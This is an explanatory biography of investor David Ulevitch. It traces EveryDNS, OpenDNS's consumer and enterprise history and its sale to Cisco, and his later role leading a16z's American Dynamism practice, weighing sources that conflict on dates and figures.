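# David Ulevitch: from EveryDNS and OpenDNS to Andreessen Horowitz

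## EveryDNS, a free naming service started at university (2001–2010)

David Ulevitch is an American entrepreneur and investor who founded the internet companies EveryDNS and OpenDNS. He now leads the American Dynamism practice at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. The practice invests in defense, manufacturing, public safety and other fields that a16z says serve the US national interest. When the firm announced a $1.1 billion fund for AI hardware in August 2026, it named Ulevitch as one of two people who lead many of its hardware and manufacturing investments. The firm also helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a campaign fund that may accept donations of any size, as Johnston (2026) recounts in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile survey of the firm's portfolio.

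Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, hoping that a few will become very valuable. A general partner is a senior member of the firm who chooses and oversees its investments. Limited partners are the investors, such as pension funds and endowments, who supply the money for the firm's funds.

### How a name becomes an address

Computers on the internet reach one another through numerical addresses such as 192.0.2.10, but people prefer names. The Domain Name System (DNS) matches names to addresses, using a directory divided among many separate servers.

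When someone types example.com into a browser, the browser sends the name through the computer's operating system to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up names for users and usually belongs to their internet provider. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it returns the IP address it has stored. Otherwise, it queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .com. It then queries a .com server, which returns the names of the authoritative servers for example.com. These servers hold the domain's official records on its owner's behalf, and one of them returns the website's IP address. The resolver stores the address for a while and passes it to the browser, which connects to the website.

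EveryDNS provided the authoritative side of this exchange to people who owned domains. OpenDNS, which Ulevitch launched in 2006, provided recursive resolvers to people trying to reach other people's domains. When an authoritative service goes down, its customers' domains become unreachable by name for everyone as the copies held in resolvers expire. An outage at a recursive resolver affects only the people who depend on it, but they can reach almost nothing by name.

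### San Diego and St. Louis

Most of what is public about Ulevitch's early years comes from Ulevitch himself, at greatest length in the Modern CTO podcast episode *David Ulevitch*. In the summer after eighth grade, he emailed the owner of ElectriCiti, a small internet provider in the San Diego area, and asked for a job. He got something between an internship and a job, and worked there after school and in the summers for several years. He learned Unix, routing and peering, which is the direct exchange of traffic between networks. ElectriCiti was a good place to learn about peering because it had helped to found Packet Clearing House, an organization that was setting up an early internet exchange point on the San Diego campus of the University of California.

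In eleventh grade he interviewed the chief executive of MP3.com, a local music start-up, for his school newspaper, and turned the interview into an internship and then a job. He watched the company grow from 30 people to more than 300 at the height of the dot-com boom. In 2000 he went to Washington University in St. Louis, although friends had told him that university would be a waste of time for someone who already understood computers. He chose anthropology, partly because he knew he would never be a computer scientist. On the podcast he called himself a "duct tape programmer", someone who writes enough code to show that something is possible and leaves better engineers to build it properly.

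*An enterprising advocate*, from Washington University in St. Louis, lists Ulevitch as a 2004 graduate. He told the university's interviewer that his degree had proved more useful than he expected. He gave the example of parental controls, where he found that a mother in Berkeley and a mother in Salt Lake City want to block quite different things.

### Running EveryDNS

Ulevitch remembers registering a domain name in 2001 through Network Solutions, then the dominant seller, as complicated and very expensive. An owner also needed access to name servers to hold the domain's records. Ulevitch built EveryDNS to manage his own records from a web page. On 18 May 2001, the site's home page listed the launch as one day away. In the sale announcement discussed in Slashdot's *DynDNS.com Acquires EveryDNS* (2010), Ulevitch dated the launch to June 2001, when he was a freshman. Either the launch slipped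 or he misremembered the date by a few weeks.

A customer asked the company that had sold the domain to list EveryDNS's servers as authoritative, then entered the records in a web form. The site stored them in a database, and scripts converted the database into the compact files that the name-server software read. EveryDNS also offered dynamic DNS for people whose home IP address changed. A small program on the customer's machine reported each new address and EveryDNS updated the record, so a web server at home could keep a fixed name.

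Eight months after the launch, Weekly, Lawrence and Porter (2002, *svlug-secondary_dns*) argued over the service on the mailing list of a Silicon Valley Linux users' group. David Weekly, a friend of Ulevitch's, said it had more than 3,500 accounts, 1,600 domains and 5,600 DNS records, so many people must have signed up without hosting anything. J C Lawrence doubted that it was needed. He paid a commercial rival, easyDNS, about $25 a year, after finding that friends who ran name servers for him moved house or forgot. Aaron Porter liked the idea but objected to the software, tinydns by Daniel J. Bernstein, because its license did not meet the accepted definition of open source.

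Ulevitch, who was 20, joined in to defend himself. He wrote that most of his users were on cable or home DSL lines. Others had websites with a hosting company and did not want to depend on it to change their records when they left. He had servers in the Netherlands, Fremont and San Diego, and had just obtained space in St. Louis. He could read and alter the code of tinydns, and he found it more secure and stable than BIND, the standard program, which he called the "Buggy Internet Name Daemon". He offered to block all EveryDNS traffic from reaching Lawrence's machines, since Lawrence saw no value in it.

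In a 2026 interview with Arena Magazine's *Principals*, Ulevitch said that nobody wrote a better version of BIND until he came along. The 2002 message casts some doubt on that claim, since his company was then running on tinydns, another man's better replacement for BIND, and he was praising it. The two remarks do not flatly contradict each other, because in the interview he was talking about OpenDNS, which did a different job from tinydns.

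EveryDNS was free to use. In *David Ulevitch*, the post announcing that a16z had hired him, Casado (2018) described the service as funded entirely by donations and joked that it was the first use of the shareware model for software delivered over the internet. Shareware is software that people can try for free and pay for if they like it. The comparison fits because donors got something in return. EveryDNS reserved at least one feature for them, the records that help receiving mail servers spot forged email, and several Slashdot users recalled in 2010 that a single donation had bought lifetime service. One had given $10 in the early 2000s and was still using it.

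By the time Ulevitch graduated, donations covered his rent and food in San Francisco while he tinkered with other things. Casado called EveryDNS "a real business" by then, though Ulevitch said on Modern CTO that it was not an amazing company. The model had a weakness, because a one-off donation had to cover monthly server costs for as long as the donor's domain existed.

On Friday 1 December 2006, EveryDNS came under a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a server with junk traffic until genuine requests fail. At its peak, more than 400 megabits per second hit each of EveryDNS's four locations, according to Slashdot's *EveryDNS Under Botnet DDoS Attack*. The attackers were targeting certain websites whose records EveryDNS held, some of them apparently "nefarious domains", and Ulevitch described his service as collateral damage. He told Dark Reading, in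 *DNS Service Under DDOS Attack*, that the fake requests were arriving at tens of thousands per second and looked like real ones.

OpenDNS, by then a few months old, kept its own domain's records with EveryDNS, which Ulevitch still owned and ran as a separate business. OpenDNS's website went down for about half an hour, the company told Dark Reading, though HITB's *EveryDNS, OpenDNS Under Botnet DDoS Attack* (2006) put the outage at about 90 minutes. OpenDNS's recursive service was unaffected because users reach a resolver by its numerical address and don't need an authoritative server to find it.

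### The sale to Dyn, and the claim to be the largest

In January 2010 Ulevitch sold EveryDNS to Dyn, a DNS company in Manchester, New Hampshire, whose main consumer brand was DynDNS.com. Dyn (2010) called it the first acquisition in its nearly twelve-year history and said that Ulevitch had picked it from several suitors, but gave no price. Ulevitch wrote to his users that it was time to put the service in more capable hands. Prince (2011) wrote in *Exiled EveryDNS Users Welcome at CloudFlare!* that Ulevitch sold it to concentrate on OpenDNS. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's co-founder, had dinner with Ulevitch soon after the sale. Ulevitch recalled on Modern CTO that by the time he left university, GoDaddy had made registering a domain easy for almost anybody, and the need for his first company had faded.

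Figures for the size of EveryDNS when Ulevitch sold it to Dyn conflict. The usual account is that it reached nearly 100,000 users within a few years of its launch. Dyn's press release on the sale gives "over 300,000 domains" near the top and "over 400,000 domains and 300,000 users" further down. In December 2010, EveryDNS said almost 500,000 websites relied on it, which is odd for a service that Dyn was closing to new customers. An outside tally from the end of November 2010 found only about 135,000 domains.

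The figures may differ partly because people were counting different things. Prince wrote that nearly half a million domains had used EveryDNS since 2001, a running total that would include domains that had since lapsed or moved. Ulevitch's announcement that EveryDNS had "delivered" service to 400,000 domains can be read the same way. The outside tally could have missed country domains, or those that used EveryDNS only as a backup. The number of domains in active use was probably in the low hundreds of thousands, though nobody published a definitive count.

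The same doubt applies to the claim that EveryDNS became the world's largest free DNS service. Ulevitch makes it on his own website, and Washington University in St. Louis repeats it almost word for word in his trustee biography. EveryDNS described itself in similar terms in 2010. None of the three cites a ranking. Autarchy of the Private Cave's *List of free DNS services* (2006) includes EveryDNS, with a limit of 20 names per user, and at least seven rivals, some of which set no limit.

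Whether EveryDNS was the largest free DNS provider depends on the definition. Registrars such as GoDaddy commonly include DNS hosting when they sell a domain, and if that counts as free, there were far bigger providers. DynDNS gave away names under its own domains, such as example.dyndns.org, and Dyn had 4 million users of all kinds by the end of 2010. EveryDNS may well have been the largest independent service that hosted customers' own domains for free, but that claim is narrower than the one in the biographies and is still unproven.

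### WikiLeaks, eleven months later

Ulevitch told Arena Magazine that he fell in love with DNS partly because no government runs it and it felt "very apolitical". In December 2010, EveryDNS became briefly famous for a decision that many people took to be political and that is still associated with him. He no longer owned the company by then. Dyn had owned it since January, as the Portland Press Herald noted at the time, and Softpedia also called EveryDNS a Dyn subsidiary.

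WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, had begun releasing secret US diplomatic cables, and attackers were flooding its site. EveryDNS held the authoritative records for wikileaks.org free of charge, as it did for its other domains. At 10 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 1 December, it gave WikiLeaks 24 hours' notice by email, Twitter and website chat. It received no reply and ended the service at 10 p.m. on Thursday 2 December, according to The Register's *Wikileaks' DNS pulls plug, citing collateral DDoS damage* (2010). Associated Press' *WikiLeaks dropped by domain name provider* (2010) also reports that the service ended late on Thursday. On Friday 3 December, EveryDNS also dropped the domains for which it served only as a backup, including wikileaks.ch, as Rashid (2010) reported in *WikiLeaks Remains Online Even as Nervous DNS Providers Back Away*.

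EveryDNS cited a rule in its terms of use that no member may interfere with another member's enjoyment of the service. It argued that the attacks on one customer endangered all the others, and it took no position on the cables. Within hours, network engineers were divided. On a mailing list for network operators, Randy Bush described the policy as dropping any domain whose website comes under attack, and said he hoped EveryDNS would apply it even-handedly. Bates (2010), in *wikileaks dns*, replied that the trouble must have reached the name servers themselves, and that a free service could not let its other domains go down to protect one.

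Bates has the stronger argument if EveryDNS described the attacks truthfully, and the 2006 attack shows that the danger was real. Bush's worry is harder to dismiss. It is a stretch to call an attack on a customer "interference" by that customer, and such a rule lets attackers choose who loses service. Amazon, which had hosted the WikiLeaks site until that week, said that it had fended off large attacks and had removed the site for breaking its rules.

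The practical damage was small because EveryDNS did not control the WikiLeaks domain name itself. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard scholar of internet law, first wondered on another list whether EveryDNS was the registrar, the company through which WikiLeaks had registered its name. Koch (2010), in *PIR and wikileaks.ORG*, answered that five or more parties are involved in a domain. Zittrain (2010) then concluded that WikiLeaks had only chosen a name server that no longer worked for it and could pick another at any time. DW reported that within hours WikiLeaks was directing readers to wikileaks.ch, a name that belonged to the president of the Swiss Pirate Party.

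Some early reports blamed the wrong company, easyDNS, which Lawrence had been paying $25 a year. easyDNS (2010) then agreed to serve wikileaks.ch, which alarmed at least one customer of ten years. Arena Magazine also confused the two names in the introduction to its 2026 interview, which says Ulevitch sold "EasyDNS" to Dyn.

Dyn closed the EveryDNS website on 31 August 2011, shut off the last services on 9 September, and charged $4.95 to move an account to its own paid plans. Prince, whose company Cloudflare was then young and looking for customers, offered departing users a free import tool and wrote that Ulevitch's original vision for EveryDNS had helped to inspire Cloudflare.

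## OpenDNS, from free consumer service to a $635 million sale (2006–2015)

Ulevitch moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2004 and started OpenDNS the next year, while donors were still paying for EveryDNS. In *From Technical to Product to Sales CEO*, an a16z podcast (Ulevitch and Chokshi, 2019), he says that an investor he met in California asked why he wasn't doing more with EveryDNS, and that together they came up with the idea for OpenDNS.

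The investor was Halsey Minor, a co-founder of the media company CNET. His firm, Minor Ventures, put in $2.5 million in 2005, according to Global Venturing (2014). *Startup offers free Internet security service* (Gage, 2008) reported that Minor and his partner Ron Palmeri, unlike most investors, looked for big ideas first and then found people to carry them out in the firm's offices on Fremont Street in San Francisco. A founder in that position depends heavily on one backer, and by the end of 2008 Ulevitch had lost his job as chief executive.

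### Making money from typing errors

OpenDNS opened to the public in July 2006. Users changed one setting, replacing their internet provider's resolver addresses with two from OpenDNS. Bortzmeyer (2006), in *OpenDNS makes your Internet work better*, copied the company's list of questions and answers to a mailing list for DNS operators. OpenDNS promised faster lookups because all its users shared one large cache and the nearest of its servers answered each request. It also warned people about phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, and corrected obvious typos, sending anyone who typed craigslist.og to craigslist.org.

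OpenDNS was free to use and made its money from advertisements shown to people who mistyped a domain name. When someone requests a domain that does not exist, the DNS returns an error code, NXDOMAIN, which an ordinary resolver passes on. OpenDNS instead returned the address of its own web server, so the browser loaded a page of search results with labeled advertisements next to them.

The advertisements were only sometimes relevant. A programmer named Hanselman had blogged about the service, and in a reply to his readers, Ulevitch cited the results for "hanselman.con" as a case where the ads made no sense, even though the system had already identified the site the visitor wanted.

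### The argument over false answers

A year after the launch, *DNS Start-Up Helps Users Avoid Domain Name Typos* (2007) reported that Ulevitch, then 25, had built his business without outraging the internet's technical designers. That is roughly right, though many of them had argued with him earlier.

On launch day, some network engineers compared OpenDNS to SiteFinder. In 2003 VeriSign, which runs .com and .net, had pointed every unregistered name under those endings to its own search page. Jeftovic (2006), a co-founder of the rival easyDNS, rejected the comparison in *OpenDNS* because nobody could avoid SiteFinder, whereas people chose to use OpenDNS. Ulevitch (2006), in *Sitefinder II, the sequel*, complained that his critics had left out the words "if you want". OpenDNS could apply different settings to each customer's IP address, so users could turn off the typo correction, the phishing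 protection or both.

Choice answers the complaint about consent, but there was also a technical objection, which a commenter summarized in a discussion that tumble (2006) started on the website MetaFilter. The designers of the DNS intended a name to have the same answer everywhere, and other software besides web browsers relies on those answers. A mail server that looks up a misspelled domain needs an error so that it can return the message to its sender. If it gets the address of a search page instead, it tries to deliver the mail there. Ulevitch told Hanselman's readers about a related problem with virtual private networks, which connect remote workers to an office. Some of these programs sent OpenDNS requests for the addresses of machines inside the office, which OpenDNS could not provide.

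The commenter on MetaFilter also suspected that OpenDNS was counting on most people to leave the settings alone. Both features were on unless the user opted out, as Laughing Squid, a blog by a friend of Ulevitch's, explained at the time. OpenDNS relied on its error pages for revenue, so it could offer an opt-out only if few people used it.

In the comments under Jeftovic's article, John Berryhill pointed out that someone at 50 Fremont Street had registered schwinnbicyclepumps.com on launch day. Wired News had given the domain as an example of one that nobody owned. Ulevitch replied that his company had taken the name so that nobody could put a porn site there. OpenDNS users who visited it got results for bicycle pumps, while everyone else still got an error. Berryhill answered that Schwinn, the bicycle maker, would never find out that OpenDNS was making money from its trademark.

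A sharper dispute came in November 2006 over .cm, which is Cameroon's country domain and also what people type when they miss the "o" in .com. The registry had begun to return a working address for unregistered names, and OpenDNS let its users override those answers. Martin Hannigan, who had supported OpenDNS in July, withdrew his support because the company was now replacing a registry's official answers. Ulevitch said users had asked for the feature and had to switch it on themselves. Hannigan was right that this went further than replacing errors, though it is hard to see how an optional setting harmed the people who chose it.

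Matthew Elvey, another commenter, worried that if OpenDNS became dominant, it could get away with abuses such as quietly sending 1% of lookups for google.com to its own search page. Ulevitch answered that anyone unhappy with OpenDNS could stop using it, offered to announce changes to its terms in a public feed, and invited Elvey to lunch. Unlike someone who set up the service at home, a pupil can't stop using it if the school has chosen it. Domain Incite later put the number of schools using OpenDNS at about 25,000.

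### From blocking sites to predicting them

A resolver that can replace an error with a search page can also send users to a warning page instead of a dangerous site. Ulevitch compared the DNS to a phone book and told Chokshi that he wanted to give each person a custom one. A household with small children could get a different answer for Playboy.com than the household next door. In May 2007 OpenDNS began letting customers choose what to filter.

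At launch, OpenDNS identified phishing sites to block by watching for abnormal DNS behavior and by working with services such as Spamhaus, which track online fraudsters, according to *Wired News on alternative DNS lookup to block adfarms, phishers*. In October 2006 it added PhishTank, a public website where volunteers submit suspected phishing pages and other volunteers check them. eWeek's *OpenDNS Fills the PhishTank* gave an early count of 462 confirmed pages, a little over half of those submitted. By 2010 the company had announced a count of more than a million phishing links, VentureBeat reported.

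Berryhill pointed out a gap in the method in the first week. A phishing email can link directly to a numerical address, and then the browser never queries a resolver. Another commenter replied that he had seen plenty of phishing sites that did use names, so the method still offered some protection.

OpenDNS became known for security during two scares. In July 2008, according to the timeline on OpenDNS's website, the researcher Dan Kaminsky recommended switching to the service. He had found a flaw that let attackers plant false addresses in resolvers. In February 2009 the company blocked Conficker, a worm whose copies looked up long lists of domains to find instructions from its makers.

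Conficker shows why a resolver's records are useful. Criminals often control infected computers through domains that they change frequently. If machines known to be infected all start requesting a domain that nobody requested last week, that domain is suspect before anyone has examined it. Dan Hubbard, formerly chief technology officer of the security company Websense, joined OpenDNS in March 2012 to develop this side of the business. That December, the company founded a research team, Security Labs, to look for such patterns in its traffic. In February 2013, Hubbard presented Security Graph, a system for predicting which domains would turn out to be malicious. The aim was to block sites "before they actually become malicious" (Channel Futures, *OpenDNS Raises $35M, Plans More R&D, Go to Market Acceleration*).

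OpenDNS's best example is Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It contacted its makers through domains generated by a formula. OpenDNS says it discovered some of those domains in November 2013, before researchers had reverse-engineered the program and worked out the formula.

Nearly all the evidence that the predictions worked comes from the company. In its 2014 funding announcement, OpenDNS wrote that it processed more than a million new internet events a second and regularly caught threats that no other security company had identified. It gave no false alarm rate, and a system that blocks sites in advance could look effective just by blocking too much. The announcement also quoted a survey of security practitioners in which 43% rated OpenDNS as "high value", which is a good sign of its reputation but doesn't measure its accuracy.

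OpenDNS counted a million free users in August 2007 and 50 million in July 2013, when it was answering 50 billion requests a day. These users brought in very little advertising revenue, but Ulevitch told Arena Magazine that the company would never have succeeded with businesses if it had not started with consumers, because its security research drew on the data they had generated.

### Removal and return, 2008–2009

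On 5 November 2008 Nand Mulchandani replaced Ulevitch as chief executive, and Ulevitch became chief technology officer. Computerwoche reported the change without giving a reason. Mulchandani had run security strategy at the software company VMware, which had bought his start-up. He planned to expand the consumer service and to sell OpenDNS to businesses for their branch offices and remote workers. The company was handling between 8 and 9 billion lookups a day and made its money from search advertisements.

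Ulevitch later told Chokshi more bluntly that his original investor had fired him. Casado, announcing Ulevitch's move to a16z in 2018, wrote that the investor had asked Ulevitch to step aside. *David Ulevitch is now a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz*, whose author had profiled Minor in 2008, says that Minor's personal spending frustrated his co-investors and left the founders he had backed, including Ulevitch, in a precarious position.

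The financial crisis then gave Ulevitch a way back. In 2009, new investors bought out his existing investor, who needed cash. Xconomy's *OpenDNS Secures Series A Financing Round* (2009) dates a funding round to 9 July but gives no amount, and Sequoia Capital dates its partnership with OpenDNS to the same year. Ulevitch spoke of two buyers, presumably Sequoia and Greylock Partners, the venture firms that put in another $4.5 million in 2010. He also met a16z's founders during this period. Casado adds that the deal simplified the company's ownership, which made it easier to recruit people and raise money. Ulevitch returned as chief executive in late 2009, after 11 months by his own count.

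Later accounts disagree about the dates. Ulevitch told Chokshi that he was out of the job for most of 2008, but he still held it in early November of that year. Casado's account fits the reports of the time better. He wrote that a16z's founders met Ulevitch in 2009, six months after the demotion, which would put the meeting around May, shortly before the July funding round.

Casado does not mention Mulchandani, which affects who gets credit for the turn to business customers. OpenDNS launched its first major product for businesses, OpenDNS Enterprise, in September 2009. If Ulevitch's count of eleven months from 5 November 2008 is right, Mulchandani was in charge until early October 2009, after the launch. Mulchandani had also announced the plan in his first week. Ulevitch may well have built much of the product as chief technology officer, and he ran the company through nearly all the growth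 that followed. But when he dates the change of direction to the end of 2009, or to 2010 as he did in Arena Magazine, he is describing when the whole company committed to it.

Ulevitch acknowledges his own part in the trouble. As chief technology officer, he saw that nobody was setting clear priorities or firing people who did poor work, and he blamed Mulchandani. Then he realized that he hadn't done those things either. He told Chokshi that he came back a better listener and no longer believed that a chief executive must have all the answers.

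### Selling to businesses

Ulevitch found that consumers would rather spend $5 at Starbucks than $5 a month on security. Companies were more willing to pay, and some were already using OpenDNS for free. In 2009 a large oil and gas company that used the service on its rigs and in its offices asked for a support contract because its own rules required one. OpenDNS set up a phone number that rang two engineers in turn and then Ulevitch, and quoted $100,000. The customer, which had been bringing in about $2 a year in advertising, signed at once. Two or three other companies that had made similar requests earlier also signed.

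The new business needed different people. About half the staff had no interest in enterprise software and quit. Others could not get used to customers who objected to sudden changes. The oil company complained when OpenDNS redesigned its control panel overnight, because the company's training manuals and videos showed the old one. Ulevitch thought only three of the roughly 30 people at OpenDNS before the move to enterprise software were left 12 to 18 months later. Michelle Law, who had spent seven years at Greylock and later became chief operating officer, helped him see how much of the team had to change. He also had to learn to sell. He loved giving the pitch but hated negotiating, and when a customer asked for a discount, his instinct was to raise the price.

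In *Security and Advertising*, Ulevitch gave a more principled reason for the change. He argued that advertisers want tracking, pop-ups and animated ads that attackers can exploit, which are things a security company exists to protect people from. Even a company that starts with careful ads will need more revenue every year and will get it from shadier or more intrusive ones. If users pay, the company has no reason to work against them. The argument is good, but he made it only after the advertising business had disappointed him. He cited sales growth for 2012 in the essay, and OpenDNS kept showing ads to its free users until June 2014.

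Sales more than doubled in each of the three years to 2012, according to the essay. In July 2012, Ulevitch wrote on his blog, *per veritatem vis*, that 90% of customers renewed every year and that OpenDNS would become the largest security company in the world. A few weeks later, he predicted that every major security company of the day would be gone or irrelevant within three to five years.

In November 2012 OpenDNS combined its business products under the name Umbrella and extended them to laptops and phones outside the office. An office router can send every lookup on its network to OpenDNS, but without Umbrella, a laptop in a café would normally use the café's resolver and lose that protection. In January 2014 the company added a proxy, a server that inspects traffic between the user and a website. This dealt with a weakness of DNS blocking, which has to allow or refuse a whole domain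 even if only one page on it is dangerous.

Sutter Hill Ventures invested in early 2013, and its managing director Stefan Dyckerhoff, a former executive at the network equipment maker Juniper, joined the board. Ulevitch had met him at Davos, he told users in a letter (OpenDNS, 2013). In May 2014 OpenDNS raised $35 million from its existing backers and six new ones, including Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment. By then it had more than 10,000 business customers. *OpenDNS raises $35 million* (Murphy, 2014) listed its prices as $28 to $42 per user per year. Ulevitch told Dark Reading that the money would go toward collecting more data and blocking more threats (*OpenDNS Receives $35M Investment in Enterprise Security Vision*).

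A month later OpenDNS stopped showing advertisements. The technology blog Initial Charge noted that the redirections ended too, so users who mistyped a domain name now got the plain error that critics had wanted in 2006.

### The sale to Cisco

Cisco announced on 30 June 2015 that it would buy OpenDNS. Employees were increasingly working on devices and networks that their companies' security staff could not see, and Cisco (2015) wanted a service that could monitor these without new equipment. It also expected nearly 50 billion devices to be online by 2020. In *Here's why Cisco will spend $635 million in cash on OpenDNS*, Higginbotham (2015) emphasized the second reason, because OpenDNS had begun to show companies which connected devices were on their networks and how those devices were behaving. Cisco's earlier investment in OpenDNS may have helped it get the deal. Baker, reporting for Reuters,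 noted that Cisco's stakes in start-ups often come with rights that give it an advantage over other buyers.

Cisco described the price as $635 million "in cash and assumed equity awards", not counting retention incentives for staff, though many reports said it was all cash. Assumed equity awards are employees' stock options and similar grants that the buyer takes over. In its later accounts, Cisco recorded a purchase price of $545 million. That figure includes awards that employees had already earned but excludes those they would earn only by staying, which probably explains most of the difference. Cisco valued OpenDNS's technology at $43 million and its customer relationships at $15 million, and recorded $493 million as goodwill, the part of the price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets.

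Cisco paid a high price for the size of the business. In *Cisco closes in on OpenDNS*, an analysis for 451 Research, Daly estimated that OpenDNS had signed about $40 million of contracts in the previous year, so Cisco was paying some 15 times that. Cisco had paid about 11 and 8 times annual sales for its two larger security purchases, Sourcefire and IronPort. As a multiple of sales, the OpenDNS price was even higher, because a growing subscription company signs contracts faster than it can count them as sales. But Daly expected OpenDNS's contracts for 2015 to reach about $60 million, double the year before.

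Published figures for the capital OpenDNS raised range from under $50 million to about $70 million. The best is $53 million, which a company spokesperson gave SecurityWeek for *OpenDNS Raises $35 Million to Expand Its Cloud Security Services* in May 2014. The rounds with known amounts ($2.5 million in 2005, $4.5 million in 2010, $9.3 million in 2013 and $35 million in 2014) add up to $51.3 million, and the undisclosed 2009 round could account for the rest. The $70 million figure seems to come from a statement, which Murphy attributed to the company, that the 2014 round had doubled the total, when it had nearly tripled it. The figure of under $50 million appeared in the 2018 article on Ulevitch's move to a16z and may leave out Minor's original investment.

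If OpenDNS had raised $53 million, Cisco paid 12 times that capital. The ratio would be about 9 if OpenDNS had raised $70 million and almost 13 if it had raised $50 million. Each investor's return depended on what it had paid and how much of the company it owned at the sale, so these ratios don't measure returns. For example, if an early investor had paid $5 million for what became a tenth of the company, its share of the $635 million would have been $63.5 million, nearly 13 times its investment. A late investor who had paid $35 million for the same share would have received less than twice its investment. Founders and employees also received part of the sale price. Whatever the new investors paid Minor for his shares in 2009 went to him, so it does not count as capital raised by OpenDNS.

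At the time of the sale, Ulevitch said OpenDNS had 65 million users in more than 150 countries. The Next Web's *Cisco acquires cloud security company OpenDNS for $635 million* (2015) reported that he assured them the service would keep working as before. Cisco completed the purchase on 26 August 2015. Ulevitch had predicted the end of the big security companies three years earlier, and he later called Cisco the largest of them.

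## From Cisco to head of American Dynamism (2015–2026)

Ulevitch moved to Cisco with OpenDNS in August 2015. Sixteen months later, Cisco put him in charge of its whole security business as senior vice president and general manager. He replaced David Goeckeler, who had moved up to run networking. Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, congratulated Ulevitch on Twitter on 8 December 2016, as Kerner reported in *Cisco Security Business Group Continues to Accelerate Growth* (2016), though a profile on the workplace-ratings site Comparably dates his title to March 2017.

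His a16z biography describes a business with $2.4 billion in annual revenue and more than 5,000 staff. The revenue figure fits the end of his time there. Security products brought in $540 million in the last quarter before his promotion, an annual rate of just under $2.2 billion. Cisco (2018) reported security revenue of $2.353 billion for the fiscal year that ended in July 2018, his last full year. That was an increase of 9%, slightly below the double-digit growth Ulevitch had described to Kerner when he said Cisco might be the only security company of its size growing that fast.

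*In David Ulevitch, Cisco Has Found Its (Alternative) Rock Star Security Leader* (Parizo, July 2017) called the appointment surprising but excellent. Parizo, an industry analyst, expected friction because Ulevitch wanted to deliver security over the internet, as OpenDNS did, while Cisco still made much of its money from selling equipment. He also thought Cisco had confused customers with several recent product launches. He described the job as a revolving door that people usually left within one to two years, and Ulevitch also left in less than two.

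At Cisco he also got his first government customers, including the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the federal government. He never served in the military, but he worked with many veterans there. In The Full Ratchet's *American Dynamism*, a 2026 podcast interview, he traced his interest in defense to that experience. According to Sourcery's *$635M Exit → $600M Fund*, he also learned that a deal worth more than $10 million could take years, and that the buyer was sometimes "betting their career" on it.

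### Why he first turned a16z down

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, had founded the networking company Nicira and sold it to VMware for $1.26 billion. Ulevitch answered "not now" when Casado first suggested that he join the firm. He explained in Business Insider India's *He sold his last company to Cisco for $635 million* (2018) that he still had work to finish at Cisco.

He gave The Full Ratchet a longer version. Andreessen Horowitz's recruiter for general partners contacted him every year after the OpenDNS sale, and in the third year Ulevitch agreed to talk. By then another venture firm, which he did not name, had made him want to be an investor, but not there. One of its partners had arrived half an hour late and spent the interview talking about himself. Andreessen Horowitz had once politely declined to invest in OpenDNS, and Ulevitch had stayed in touch with its founders, Marc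 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Horowitz told him he could do whatever he wanted if he joined.

The two versions are consistent except for a small discrepancy in dates. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that he stayed at Cisco for three and a half years, a year and a half longer than his contract required. But he arrived in late August 2015, and Casado announced Ulevitch's move to a16z on 2 October 2018, so he could not have stayed much longer than three years.

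The firm hired him to invest in enterprise software, working most closely with Casado and another general partner, Peter Levine. In his announcement, Casado predicted a decade of great software companies that would sell to businesses by subscription. Ulevitch told Business Insider India that he would look beyond security and was especially interested in how AI could help companies analyze their data, but neither he nor Casado mentioned defense.

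Ulevitch told Arena Magazine that he took a break from investing in cybersecurity, his own specialty, for his first five or six years at Andreessen Horowitz. He said he returned to it because AI gives defenders a better chance against attackers.

### How the practice began

The change started with Anduril, a weapons company. Andreessen Horowitz first invested in Anduril in 2019, and Ulevitch's biography lists it among the investments he led. He told The Full Ratchet that he made his first defense investment a year after joining the firm and that it paved the way for American Dynamism. He did not name the company, but the date fits the Anduril investment.

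The firm had some experience in the field before he joined. Katherine Boyle, now a general partner, says that in 2016 a16z led the Series A of Shield AI, which makes autonomous military aircraft. (A Series A is usually a company's first large round of venture capital.) But the firm had no separate team for such companies and no name for them as a group.

In a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a 2025 conversation among the people involved, Horowitz recalled that he and Andreessen believed in an abstract way that American business and defense had to come back together, but had no plan. Then Ulevitch told them that he wanted to recruit Boyle, who he said had a very good idea, and asked them to speak to her. She proposed building a practice and calling it American Dynamism. Horowitz said that he and Andreessen were very easy to persuade.

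Andreessen divided the credit a little differently in the same conversation, saying that "David and then Katherine" had developed the ideas. Other accounts give more weight to one person or another:

- Sourcery's *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z's American Dynamism Fund* leaves Boyle out of its title, but traces the fund to a thesis that she and Ulevitch shared. It lists the two as former rivals who now lead the practice together.
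- The firm's introduction to Boyle, Hays and Coogan (2025), *Startups & Defense*, calls Boyle "the architect of the American Dynamism thesis".
- a16z's *American Dynamism* page describes Ulevitch as the practice's leader and Boyle as its cofounder.

Horowitz's account is the most convincing because it is specific and he takes little credit for himself. He credits Boyle with the name and the proposal for a practice, and Ulevitch with the decision to bring her in. Ulevitch's Anduril investment came first, so he can fairly say that he was working in the field before it had a name at a16z, but that doesn't make him the practice's sole founder. Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, calls him the partner who runs the fund, which describes his present job but doesn't establish who thought of the practice.

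The starting date is also uncertain. Boyle and Ulevitch wrote in *It's Time to Build For America* (May 2023) that the firm had formalized the practice "a little more than a year ago", which points to early 2022. Sourcery dates the fund's start to around 2020, and Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet in early 2026 that a16z had been doing this under a name for more than five years. The early 2022 date is more reliable because the two partners wrote about it soon after the event. The earlier dates may refer to the first investments or conversations.

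### What counts as American Dynamism

Boyle and Ulevitch wrote in 2023 that American Dynamism was a philosophy that did not fit into one sector. Their examples included rockets, weapons, and Propel, which helps people who receive government assistance access their benefits. Ulevitch still defines the practice broadly. He told The Full Ratchet that it covers whatever serves the national interest, by which he means anything that helps Americans own a home in a safe neighborhood with good schools, in a country that can defend itself. Almost any useful company could qualify under that definition. He said healthcare would also be included if a16z did not have another team for it.

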